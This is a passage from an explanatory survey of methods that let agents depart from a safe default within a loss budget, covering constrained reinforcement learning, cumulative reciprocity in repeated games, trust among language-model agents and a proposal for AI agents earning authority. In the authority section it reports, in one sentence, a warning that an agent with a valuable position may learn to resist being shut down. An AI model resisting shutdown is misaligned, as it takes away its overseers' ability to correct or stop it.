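$$R_{h-1} = \sum_{i<h}\big[(1+\lambda)\,\hat c_i - c_i - \rho_{i,h}\,d_i\big].$$

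Here $c_i$ is the agent's cost at step $i$, $\hat c_i$ is the least the default could have cost at that step, and $\rho_{i,h}$ is the part of $\Gamma_i$ that falls at step $h$ or later. The last term is the reserve for harm that past departures may still cause.

In the cooling example, $\Gamma_1$ is $2+3+2=7$. If costs never fall below 10, the first budget is 2, so the agent may turn the cooling down by at most two sevenths of a notch in the first hour. If it waits an hour, its budget is 4 and $\Gamma_2$ is 5, so it may turn the cooling down by up to four fifths of a notch. If it waits two hours, it may turn the cooling down by up to three notches, because the episode ends before any later effects occur.

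The rule is stricter than necessary. A departure of 0.8 of a notch in the first hour would stay within all three limits if the agent then followed the default. The rule forbids this departure because it counts all the later costs against the allowance already available, without adding the allowances still to come. The formula for $R_{h-1}$ also omits any unused $b$ from earlier steps, which the agent could safely include. If the agent in the example knew only that costs can't be negative, its budget after one default hour would be 2, although 3 would be safe.

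More importantly, the agent gains no budget by having lower costs than the default. It can't see what the default would have cost, so it uses the pessimistic estimate $\hat c_i$, which is never higher than the agent's own cost. All of its budget must come from allowances. If $\lambda$ and $b$ are both zero, the agent can never depart, however much departing would reduce costs.

### What the agent has to know in advance

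The guarantee depends on knowing $\varepsilon$ and the effects $k_0, k_1$ and so on. Yang, Li and colleagues derive the effects from three Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change when an input changes by one unit. These are $L_c$ for the cost, $L_f$ for the next state and $L_\pi$ for the default's action. They also assume a known function $p(n)$ that limits how far apart two runs of the default can be after $n$ steps if they start one unit apart. Then

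$$k_0 = L_c, \qquad k_n = L_c\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_f\,p(n-1).$$

Overestimating these constants only makes the agent more cautious, but underestimating them can break the guarantee.

The default's ability to recover matters most in long episodes. Suppose $k_0$ is 1, $k_1$ is 2 and the allowance is 1 per step. If the default halves any remaining disturbance at each step, $\Gamma$ never exceeds 5, so the first departure can be as large as 0.2. If disturbances never fade, $\Gamma_1$ is 199 in an episode of 100 steps, so the first departure can be at most about 0.005.

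The assumptions suit systems that change smoothly, such as temperatures and voltages, but not a machine that works normally up to some speed and breaks just above it. The limit also covers only one episode at a time. An agent could leave the server room hot at the end of one episode, and the comparison for the next would start both policies from that hot room.

### What the limit costs in reward

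The agent can use any learned policy to propose actions. If a proposed action is too far from the default action, the agent takes the nearest permitted one instead. The limit therefore holds even if the learned policy is random.

The limit can also prevent the agent from ever matching the best unrestricted policy. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance between that policy's action and the default's in any state, and $L_h$ the most that one unit of change in the action at step $h$ can alter the reward from then on. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that the best policy under their rule loses at most an expected

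$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} L_h\left[\eta - \frac{\lambda\varepsilon + b + \max\{0, R_{h-1}\}}{\Gamma_h}\right]^+$$

per episode, where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. If the best cooling policy is always within one notch of the default, the terms for the three hours are at most 5/7, 3/5 and 0 of a notch, so the loss is at most about 1.3 times the value of a notch. More training can't remove this loss.

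The full algorithm, ACRL, learns a policy that takes the restriction into account. Its regret relative to the best permitted policy grows as the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when the environment's probabilities have a suitable linear form.

### Scheduling work in a data centre

Yang, Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated data centre that can postpone some of its work until renewable power is available. Each hour, the agent decides how much energy to use. The reward rises with revenue and falls with carbon emissions, and the cost is $x^2 + x + 1$, where $x$ is the backlog of unfinished work. The default keeps the backlog small without regard to carbon or revenue. The simulation used 2019 data on Californian renewable generation and demand for cloud computing. They trained the agent for 4,000 episodes based on the first three months and tested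 it on the last two.

The default's total cost averaged 27.92 and reached 34.95 in the worst test episode. An ordinary learner that ignored cost averaged 2,070.14, with a worst case of 5,015.62. A learner with a limit on its average cost met that limit, but it broke the step-by-step limit in 27.5% of cases with $\lambda=2$ and in 58.6% with the looser $\lambda=6$. A looser limit can lead to more violations because a learner that uses most of its average allowance will often exceed it in individual episodes. Every policy that followed the new rule stayed within the step-by-step limit, including one that proposed random actions.

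ACRL always had lower regret than an ordinary learned policy whose actions the agent corrected afterwards, so training the policy with the restriction in place helped. In a second simulation, of running AI models on stored renewable energy, ACRL gave up more reward than the learner that had to meet its limit only on average. This loss shrank when $\lambda$ rose from 5 to 7.

These limits were loose. With $\lambda=2$ and $b=2$, the agent could incur up to three times the default's cost plus 2 an hour, although Yang, Li and colleagues describe the aim as doing no worse than the default. Also, a cost that grows with the square of the backlog has a Lipschitz constant only while the backlog stays within a known range. The tests therefore show that the rule prevents extreme costs, but they provide little evidence of how much an agent could gain under a tight limit.

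### Budgets that are only spent

An agent may have a fixed budget and no default to compare itself with. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) give the example of a car that must not run out of fuel. The tank is the budget, and the fuel used on each road is a cost. A quick journey adds no fuel, although a filling station can count as a negative cost. The total cost must be certain to stay within the budget at every step.

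The policy has to keep track of the cost so far. Suppose the total cost may not exceed 1, and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can receive a reward of 100 at a cost of 1. If it doesn't keep track of the first cost, it must always decline the reward to be sure of staying within the limit. If it does, it can collect the reward whenever the first cost was 0, which happens half the time.

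McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. The problem is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. If the agent takes or leaves an item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost, then finding the best policy is the knapsack problem. The goal in that problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit.

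With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. Suppose a list of jobs must be assigned to two machines, each with exactly enough time for half the total work. Any assignment that fits divides the job lengths into two equal sums, and finding such a division is also a well-known hard problem. A safe default would remove the difficulty of finding a policy within the limits, because the agent would already have one. It wouldn't make the best policy easier to find, since the knapsack problem is hard even though leaving every item behind is a safe default.

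Many practical cases are easier. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is 100, each state has at most 101 possible totals. McMahan and Zhu add the total so far to the description of the state and then use ordinary reinforcement learning. For finer costs, they round the totals and let the agent exceed its budget slightly. This approach is fast if no single cost is too large.

Their method considers only actions whose immediate cost is sure to fit the remaining budget, but this rule alone could strand the car. With ten litres left, a road that uses six is within budget, but the car will run out of fuel if the next filling station is another five litres away. The planner also has to rule out such dead ends, just as the cooling agent has to reserve budget for the way back. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that a single step-by-step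 cost calculation can handle both this kind of limit and limits on expected cost.

A spending limit can also grow with time. In *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025), total spending must stay below $ct$ after every round $t$, so an agent that spends less than $c$ in one round can save the difference for a later option that costs more than $c$. These savings come from the fixed allowance, and high rewards don't increase them.

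### Choosing actions by the remaining budget

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train policies that take the remaining budget as an input, so one policy can work with many limits. The agent learns from existing records, such as the routes of ships in the Singapore Strait, where trial and error would be dangerous. It first estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action, ignoring rewards. It then chooses only among actions whose estimated cost is within the remaining budget $\delta$.

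The agent can subtract each cost from its budget if nothing is random, but this fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action costs nothing now, but leads with equal probability to a state with a lowest future cost of 0 or one with a lowest future cost of 10. The expected cost is 5, so the agent may take the action. If it ends up in the bad state, its budget is still 5, and no action can keep the future cost within that budget.

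Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget to

$$\delta' = V(s') + \frac{\delta - Q(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the new state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, the new budget is 10 in the bad state and 0 in the good one. The agent always has an affordable action, and its expected cost is still at most 5, but an unlucky run can cost twice the original budget.

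Like Ganzfried and Sandholm's "risk what you've won in expectation", this update ignores luck. The spare budget, the amount above the lowest expected future cost, shrinks only when the agent chooses an action with a higher expected cost than the safest one.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated tasks, scaling costs so that the limit was 1. The average cost was 0.57 for 21 robot tasks, 0.67 for eight others and 0.81 for nine driving tasks. An earlier method, CAPS, also kept all three averages below 1 but earned much less reward in the driving tasks (0.38 compared with 0.69). In one robot task, the new method's average cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been well above the limit.

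### How well trained neural policies keep to a budget

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) measured how well several methods kept to their budgets in a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In six velocity tasks, a robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In 16 navigation tasks, it has to do things like reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards.

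One of the methods was PPOSaute, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget runs out. Its aim is to stay within the budget in every episode. With a budget of 5, its average cost was between 2.7 and 3.9 in five velocity tasks and 5.8 in the sixth. In the navigation tasks, the averages ranged from 6.1 to 18.1, so it exceeded the budget in all 16. (There were five training runs per task, and in three of the navigation tasks the margin of error was wide enough to include 5.)

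With a budget of 25, PPOSaute kept its average cost within the budget in all six velocity tasks and ten of the navigation tasks. An engineer with a limit of 25 could have met it on average in every task by training with a budget of 5, but the rewards were usually the same or lower. In a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the average reward fell from 9.6 to 3.7.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires's own method, UCP, penalises only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. They trained each policy with budgets from 0 to 30, then set a budget for each test. With a budget of 5, UCP's average cost was at most 4.4 in every navigation task, but slightly exceeded 5 in two velocity tasks. With a budget of 0, its cost still averaged between 0.1 and 3.4 in the navigation tasks.

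The average can be within the budget even when many episodes exceed it. The table compares UCP with four variants in the car task, over 5,000 test episodes each with a budget of 25.

| Cost limited in training | Remaining budget as input | Training budgets | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | One | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
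| Average | Yes | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average | Yes | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over budget | Yes | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess over budget (UCP) | Yes | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All five policies had an average cost below 25, but the three trained to limit average cost exceeded the budget in about a third of episodes, often by a wide margin. Penalising the excess made these overruns less common but lost some reward, while giving the policy its remaining budget as an input did not reduce their frequency.

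PPOSaute's penalty is the same for a small excess as for a large one, which gives the policy little information about how to improve. UCP's penalty grows with the excess, but the policy still has to learn from it, so mistakes in training can push costs over the limit. Yang, Li and colleagues' rule corrects the policy's actions directly, so it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. But it would be hard to apply to these navigation tasks, because it relies on small changes in action having small effects, and a collision raises the cost abruptly.

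## Cumulative reciprocity: extending trust to a partner

An agent can also depart from a safe default by helping someone who may not help in return. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In its simplest form, the donation game, a player cooperates by giving up $c$ so that the other gains a larger amount $b$. If both cooperate, each earns $b-c$, and if both defect, neither earns anything. If only one cooperates, that player loses $c$ and the other gains $b$.

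Refusing is a safe default because it never earns less than 0. Helping departs from that default and loses $c$ in the worst case. In a single round, refusing always earns more, but in a repeated game an agent's help can lead its partner to help too. The agent has no surplus at the start, so it needs a stake to help first.

### Counting defections

In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) propose a rule called CURE. The agent keeps a running count $d$, the number of times its partner has defected minus the number of times it has defected itself. It cooperates whenever $d \le \Delta$, where the tolerance $\Delta$ is a whole number chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 2, the agent defects once its partner has defected three more times than it has. If the partner then cooperates while the agent defects, $d$ falls back to 2 and the agent cooperates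 again.

A limit on the agent's total loss follows from the rule. Suppose that after $T$ rounds the agent has defected $n_A$ times and its partner $n_B$ times, so $d = n_B - n_A$. The agent's total payoff is

$$b(T-n_B) - c(T-n_A) = (b-c)(T-n_B) - c\,d.$$

The first term on the right is never negative. The count $d$ rises only when the agent helps and its partner refuses, and then only by one. The agent helps only if $d$ is at most $\Delta$, so $d$ never exceeds $\Delta+1$, and the agent's total loss never exceeds $c(\Delta+1)$.

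A partner who always defects causes exactly this loss, by accepting help in the first $\Delta+1$ rounds and never returning it. (Li and colleagues put the number of rounds at $\Delta$, but under their rule the agent still helps when $d$ equals $\Delta$.) CURE is therefore a budget rule with a stake of $c(\Delta+1)$. Each unreturned favour uses up $c$ of the stake, and the agent recovers $c$ each time its partner helps while the agent refuses. Mutual help earns the agent $b-c$ a round but does not add to the budget.

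The bound doesn't hold in every prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator loses 5. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating can make the agent alternate too, one round behind. The agent then averages 0 per round, and its shortfall against the guaranteed 1 grows without limit, although the partner does just as badly. To rule this out, the payoffs of a lone defector and a lone cooperator must add up to at least twice the payoff from mutual defection. The donation game meets this condition, as do the payoffs Li and colleagues use in most of their simulations (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects).

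### Why counting payoffs is not enough

An agent that applied the basic budget rule directly would count its whole payoff as surplus. Suppose $b=3$, $c=1$ and the agent has a stake of 1. Ten rounds of mutual help earn each player 20. If the partner then starts to defect, the rule lets the agent keep helping, and after 20 more rounds it has lost all 20, although its total of 0 still satisfies the default's guarantee.

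The table compares the totals after 30 rounds.

| Partner's behaviour | Agent's rule | Agent's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps | Either rule | 60 | 60 |
| Defects from round 11 | Counts payoffs | 0 | 80 |
| Defects from round 11 | CURE, tolerance 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Defects from round 11 | CURE, tolerance 2 | 17 | 29 |

Counting payoffs makes betrayal profitable for the partner, which earns 80 instead of 60. In a zero-sum game, an opponent cannot profit by giving gifts and taking them back, but here the partner earned 20 while building up the agent's surplus.

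Capping the budget would not solve the problem. A partner could help in one round out of three, which gives the agent 2, and withhold help in the next two, which costs the agent 2. The agent would help every time and earn nothing overall, while the partner would collect 8 every three rounds instead of the 6 from steady cooperation.

CURE prevents both schemes because a partner cannot earn credit through mutual help. The agent refuses only when $d$ is above $\Delta$, so $d$ stays between 0 and $\Delta+1$. The agent's total therefore never falls more than $c(\Delta+1)$ below any level it has reached, so the rule protects past gains as well as the default's guarantee. A partner that knows when the game will end can still gain by defecting in the last $\Delta+1$ rounds, which saves it $c$ each time.

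### Equal payoffs

The count also limits how far the partner can get ahead. In the donation game, the partner's total minus the agent's is $(b+c)d$, which is at most $(b+c)(\Delta+1)$. In the example, this maximum is 4 units with no tolerance and 12 with a tolerance of 2. It doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the difference in average payoff shrinks to zero. Li and colleagues prove that average payoffs become equal in any symmetric game with two actions, whatever the partner does and however often the players make mistakes.

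Economists had found similar limits for simpler rules. In *Once Beaten, Never Again*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) studied a player who copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than the player's own. In a class of games that includes many standard examples, no opponent can beat this player by more than the largest payoff difference in a single round. Their 2013 paper, *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, identified the symmetric games in which no opponent can beat tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. These games include every symmetric game with two actions.

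Equal payoffs can be low, as when CURE meets a partner who always defects, but equality removes the incentive to cheat. If nobody makes mistakes, two CURE players always cooperate. If one of them earned more on average by switching to another strategy, the other player's average would rise by the same amount, which is impossible because no pair can do better than mutual cooperation. Neither player can therefore gain by switching, so CURE is in equilibrium with itself. With rare mistakes this is only approximately true, because a player can gain slightly by cooperating unconditionally.

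### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes poorly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake changes the pattern. Two CURE players with a tolerance of 2 ignore an imbalance of one or two defections. After a third, the injured player defects once, which brings the imbalance back within the tolerance, and both cooperate again.

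Li and colleagues calculate how often two CURE players with the same tolerance of at least 1 cooperate in the long run, if each action goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$:

$$1 - \varepsilon\,\frac{q+2-3\varepsilon}{q+1-2\varepsilon^2}, \quad \text{where} \quad q = 2\Delta(1-2\varepsilon).$$

With a tolerance of 1, players using cumulative reciprocity cooperate in 98.7% of rounds when errors occur 1% of the time and in 87.2% when errors occur 10% of the time. Players who always tried to cooperate would do so in 99% and 90% of rounds, respectively.

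However, CURE does not cooperate well with every cooperative strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When errors occur, this strategy and CURE each end up cooperating only half the time. Errors also weaken the loss bound, because an agent that sometimes helps by accident can lose more than $c(\Delta+1)$, even if it always means to refuse.

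### Does CURE spread?

Li and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. CURE, with a tolerance of 1, started at 0.1% of the population against one established strategy at a time. It invaded six of the nine, including unconditional defection and tit-for-tat. Against win-stay, lose-shift, it needed a starting share of 36.8% to 48.8%, depending on the error rate. It could not invade two populations that almost always cooperated, where there was little exploitation to prevent.

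In a larger simulation, CURE competed with 14,641 strategies that respond only to the previous round. CURE came to dominate when the payoff for mutual cooperation was below 3.625, with the other payoffs at 5, 1 and 0. Win-stay, lose-shift dominated from 3.675 upwards, and generous versions of tit-for-tat dominated in between. CURE is therefore most useful when the reward for mutual cooperation is modest and the temptation to defect is relatively strong.

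To test whether people behave this way, Li and colleagues recruited 172 participants online to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Mutual cooperation paid 15 pence each and mutual defection 5 pence, while a lone defector got 25 pence and a lone cooperator nothing. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which the game had a 50% chance of stopping after each round. For 43 of the 86 pairs, the computer reversed 10% of decisions. Players learned when it had reversed their own decision but not when it had reversed their partner's. Cooperation averaged 73.3% without reversals and 62.7% with them.

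The researchers then compared each person's choices in the first 20 rounds with eight strategies, including CURE with a tolerance of 3. Without errors, all eight fitted equally well. With errors, only CURE matched all 20 choices for a substantial number of people. But the screen showed how often each player had cooperated so far, which made CURE's count unusually easy to follow. The eight strategies also left out unconditional cooperation, which would lead to the same choices as CURE when the partner mostly cooperated. The experiment is good evidence that people tolerate occasional defections, but weaker evidence that they keep a running count.

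Wang, Cao and colleagues, in *A Successful Strategy for Multichannel Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, extend the count to partners who play two games at once, like companies working together on several projects. The agent adds up defections across both games. It defects in one game when the imbalance passes a first threshold and in both when it passes a second. In their simulations, this strategy spread through populations using any of ten other strategies except unconditional cooperation.

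A single count works less well if one game matters much more than the other. If the imbalance lies between the thresholds, a partner can defect in the important game and help in the trivial one every round without changing the count. An agent that picks at random which game to defect in will keep helping in the important game half the time. To limit its loss, the agent would have to weight each defection by how much harm it does.

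### Punishing a partner who demands too much

CURE has to be told in advance which action counts as cooperation, and it doesn't learn what else a partner might accept. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) presents a more flexible algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), designed to do well against several kinds of partner without rewarding those who insist on an unfair deal.

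The game of Chicken illustrates the danger. If both players yield, they get 0.5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. Yielding is the safe default because it guarantees at least 0.25. An agent that learns the best reply to its partner will yield to one who always insists, which makes bullying worthwhile. The players could instead let a public coin toss decide who insists each round and average 0.625 each.

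LAFF tries several strategies, starting with those that could earn the most. In order, it does the following:

1. It learns the best reply to the partner.
2. It insists on the deal that is best for itself, among those it can enforce.
3. It tries learning again.
4. It offers the fair deal.
5. It tries learning once more.
6. It plays the safe default.

LAFF moves on to its next strategy when its average payoff falls short of the current strategy's target by more than a margin that allows for luck and learning. It also checks for exploitation. While learning, it checks whether its own average is too far below a chosen fairness threshold, and while playing safe, whether the partner is earning more than a fair share. If either check finds exploitation, LAFF switches to the fair deal. When the deal needs enforcing, it responds to each violation by holding down the partner's payoff for a fixed number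 of rounds.

Punishing a partner can also lower the punisher's own payoff. In Chicken, taking turns needs no further enforcement, so LAFF responds to a bully by insisting in half the rounds and yielding in the other half. The bully's average drops to 0.5, below the 0.625 available from taking turns. But LAFF averages only 0.125, when it could have guaranteed 0.25 by yielding. It accepts this loss for as long as the bully persists, whereas a budget rule would forbid it once the stake and surplus ran out. The punishment does give people who know they will face LAFF a reason not to choose a bullying program.

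DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ against partners that follow a fixed rule with a short memory, partners that learn to reply to LAFF, and partners that behave unpredictably. Regret is measured against a different benchmark for each kind of partner, and for unpredictable partners the benchmark is only what LAFF could guarantee on its own. They also prove that a bully with a fixed rule and a short memory cannot average more than the fair payoff in the long run, provided LAFF can enforce a fair deal.

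These guarantees hold only for partners that meet certain conditions. A partner that follows a fixed rule must let LAFF earn at least its fairness threshold. An unpredictable partner must earn clearly less than its fair payoff when LAFF plays safe, because otherwise LAFF might treat it as an exploiter. A partner that learns must either accept any enforceable deal or accept nothing less than the fair one. A budget rule needs no such conditions because it never gives up payoff to change its partner's behavior.

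DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with 50 trials of each. In most games its regret eventually levelled off, but in three, against two kinds of partner that the theorem covers, it kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the switching tests were hard to tune and that the games may have been too short.

In a tournament of eight algorithms, two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74, and neither side could do better by switching to another of the eight. Two bullies averaged 0.48 and 0.44. But a bully matched with a simple learner was also an equilibrium, so people won't necessarily choose LAFF just because it exists.

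### How language models trust each other

AI agents built on language models increasingly work in teams, where each must decide how far to rely on the others. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) measured this by making agents pay to check each other's work. Four agents each solve one part of a password, and the team escapes if one of them volunteers the correct full password. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's part. A wrong password kills the volunteer, but if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes.

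Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that controlled when it made mistakes. Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games, which separates trust in a partner from a general reluctance to check. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which the scripted partner made a mistake.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game |
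|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked about 60% to 85% less when their partner had proved reliable. The two smaller models adjusted much less. After a mistake in the first game, most of the capable models took longer to reduce their checking, and most did not get back to the low level within the 11 games. Chen describes this slow recovery as a general pattern, but Sonnet's average was the same with and without the early mistake. The samples were small, with five runs for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of mistakes.

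The timing of mistakes also mattered. When the partner was wrong in the first two games, 57% of Sonnet's later checks were on that partner. When the same number of mistakes came in games 1 and 5, the share was 24%. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly changed, so clustering the mistakes affected how the models distributed their checks more than how many they made.

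A budget rule would treat these two histories alike if the mistakes lost the same amount, because it adds up losses no matter how far apart they are. It would also limit the next loss, which the models had no way of doing. A partner's good record made them check less, but an agent could still die and lose all its coins in that game after one unchecked answer. The game also had no obvious safe default. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and survived least often, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered.

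A longer memory does not always help such agents cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that some language models cooperated most in repeated social dilemmas when they could see up to about five past rounds, and less when they could see more. Too much history appeared to slow the recovery of trust in these models. Others cooperated consistently regardless of how much history they could see. CURE uses the whole history but reduces it to one number, so an old defection has no further effect once the partner has made up for it.

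### Authority that an agent has to earn

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a proposal from November, would let a personal AI agent earn more authority as its record improves. At the lowest of five levels, the agent can only read files, mail and calendars. The next three levels let it draft documents, then send messages, then run code or use paid services. At the highest level, it can spend money and sign or delete things, but its user must approve each action.

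The agent moves up through repeated reviews of verified work and drops after a verified incident or a sustained fall in its reputation. Reputation is a moving average of review scores between 0 and 1. The agent needs at least 0.7 to send messages and at least 0.8 to run code. If each review counts for a tenth of the average, one score of zero lowers a perfect reputation only to 0.9, so incidents need a separate penalty.

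Unlike a budget, this reputation doesn't measure how much the agent has gained for its user or how much its next action could lose. An agent could earn a high score on many small tasks and then do more damage than all of them were worth. The score doesn't reduce this danger, but spending limits and approval for the riskiest actions do.

Su tested the levels only in a simulation. Fixing the agent's authority at the third level, which allows it to send messages, reduced its success rate from 81.1% to 66.1%, mainly because it could no longer do tasks that needed more authority. Su did not compare gradual promotion with full authority from the start, so the result gives little evidence of how much harm the levels would prevent. Su also warns that an agent with a valuable position to protect may learn to resist being shut down.

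## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, the agent limits how much it can lose by departing from a default. The table lists one representative method from each.

| Method | Default | Benchmark | First funds | What counts as a gain | How it bounds the worst case | Guarantee | Gains forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk what you've won in expectation | Equilibrium strategy | Value of the game | Opponent's gifts | Average payoff against the opponent's observed action | Opponent's best reply | Expected total never below the benchmark | All errors that are not gifts, until a gift arrives |
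| CS-RNR | Near-equilibrium strategy | Value of the game | Fixed limit for each hand | Nothing, since the limit never grows | Full search for the best reply | Expected loss of at most 0.15 chips a hand | Small or rare errors, and riskier replies when far ahead |
| Phased Aggression | Mixture that uses every action | What the default would have earned | Stake of one unit | Estimated lead over the default in each phase | Learner's regret limit times its weight | Expected total at most one unit behind | Most early winnings |
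| Conservative UCB | Existing web page | 90% of the page's average | Allowance | Lower confidence bounds | A trial may earn nothing | Total of average rewards above the limit, with high probability | Rounds spent on the default because of pessimistic estimates |
| CUCRL2 | Existing policy | A set share of its expected total | Allowance | Pessimistic value of each policy used | Least favourable plausible model | Expected total above the limit, with high probability | As above, with more default steps |
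| ACRL | Hand-written controller | Default's cost plus an allowance | Allowance at every step | Nothing beyond the allowance | Known limits on how fast costs and states change | Cost within the limit at every step, with certainty | Rewards from actions too far from the default |
| CURE | Refusing to help | Zero | Stake set by the tolerance | Help received while refusing | Fixed cost of one favour | Total loss never above the stake, barring mistakes | Some cooperation with partners who use other rules |

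Hu and colleagues point out that an agent can easily protect a default by following it. The difficulty is protecting it without giving up too much. Only the first method can start without anyone accepting a loss in advance.

Firmer guarantees require more prior knowledge. ACRL can keep costs within its limit with certainty because engineers specify in advance how quickly costs can rise. Conservative UCB and CUCRL2 have to learn from noisy results, so their guarantees can fail with a small probability.

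### Three ways to count the same surplus

Suppose a default always pays 0.5 a round. An agent has tried a new option four times and received 1, 1, 0 and 1. The option's true average is 0.6. The default would have earned 2 over the same four rounds, and another trial could earn 0.5 less than the default would in that round.

| How the agent values the trials | Value | Surplus | What it can afford next |
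|---|---|---|---|
| Realised payoffs | 3 | 1 | Two more trials, even if both pay nothing |
| Expected payoffs | 2.4 | 0.4 | A trial with probability 0.8 |
| Lower confidence bound of 0 | 0 | −2 | No trial until a stake or allowance adds 2.5 |

Realised payoffs are the right measure if the agent has promised an actual total and the default's payoff is certain. GenCB, the bandit method that protects actual revenue, uses this measure. The agent has the 3 units whether they came from luck or from a good option. But those units are weak evidence about how good the option is, because an option that averaged only 0.4 would pay out at least three times in four trials 18% of the time.

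This measure fails if the default's own payoff is random, because returning to the default can then lose money. If the default paid 0 or 1 with equal probability, its total over 10,000 rounds would typically differ from the expected 5,000 by about 50. Garcelon and colleagues note that a guarantee about realised rewards would have to allow a shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

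Ganzfried and Sandholm count expected payoffs, which suits a guarantee about average winnings. A company testing a web page can't calculate expected payoffs as a player who sees the opponent's move can, because it doesn't know that the true average is 0.6. The bandit version of Phased Aggression, by Müller and colleagues, instead uses estimates that are correct on average. Errors in these estimates don't break its guarantee, but they make learning harder to analyse. A phase ends when some action looks much better than the default, and a run of lucky estimates can end it too early. Hu and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in proving how well DUET learns.

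Conservative UCB and CUCRL2 use lower confidence bounds because their guarantees are about averages that have to be estimated. Four results are too few to estimate an average well. Even a single 95% lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality would be only about 0.14, which gives a surplus of −1.45. Conservative UCB needs all its confidence intervals to be correct in every round, so its lower bound is still 0 at this point.

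The other methods avoid estimating payoffs. CURE counts actions, ACRL relies on its allowance, and CS-RNR keeps no running total.

### How fast to spend

Two agents with the same budget can get very different results. For example, an agent might play rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one eighth of a unit against an opponent who plays rock 90% of the time and scissors otherwise. Paper would win an average of 0.8 units a round.

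The agent can risk its whole budget each round by playing paper with a probability equal to the budget and the equal mixture otherwise. If the opponent plays rock three times in a row, the budget reaches one unit, enough to play paper with certainty. But if the opponent plays scissors before then, the agent loses its whole budget and can never depart from the equal mixture again, because the equal mixture earns no surplus. The same loss can happen in the first few rounds after the budget reaches one unit. In about 35% of long matches, the agent ends up with no budget against an opponent it could easily beat.

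An agent that waits until its budget covers the possible loss from full exploitation does worse here. Playing paper outright could lose a whole unit, so a budget of an eighth of a unit is never enough. In Kuhn poker, where gifts add to the budget, the agents that saved for full exploitation could eventually use it, but they won less than the agent that risked its gifts as they came in.

Phased Aggression raises its learner's weight in doubling steps. In a 10,000-round match where the opponent's moves are visible, the learner would start with less than a thousandth of the weight, so no single round could use up the stake. The agent would need about 4,000 rounds to give the learner full weight, but a few early scissors would not stop it from getting there. This agent and the one that risks its whole stake at once would each win roughly 5,000 units on average, but the hasty agent wins either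 about 8,000 or almost nothing.

Repeatedly staking the whole surplus can waste it even when no single loss takes all of it. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a coin toss that adds 50% to the amount staked on heads and takes away 40% on tails. An agent that starts with a surplus of 100 and stakes all of it every time typically has about half a unit left after 100 tosses, although a few extremely lucky runs raise the average to about 13,000. If it staked a quarter of its surplus each time, it would typically have about 186. A standard learning algorithm trained on this game also ended with less than it started with. The budget rule would permit all of these bets, since none can push the agent below its benchmark, but an agent that has wasted its surplus can't depart from the safe default again.

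### What has to be true for the rule to work

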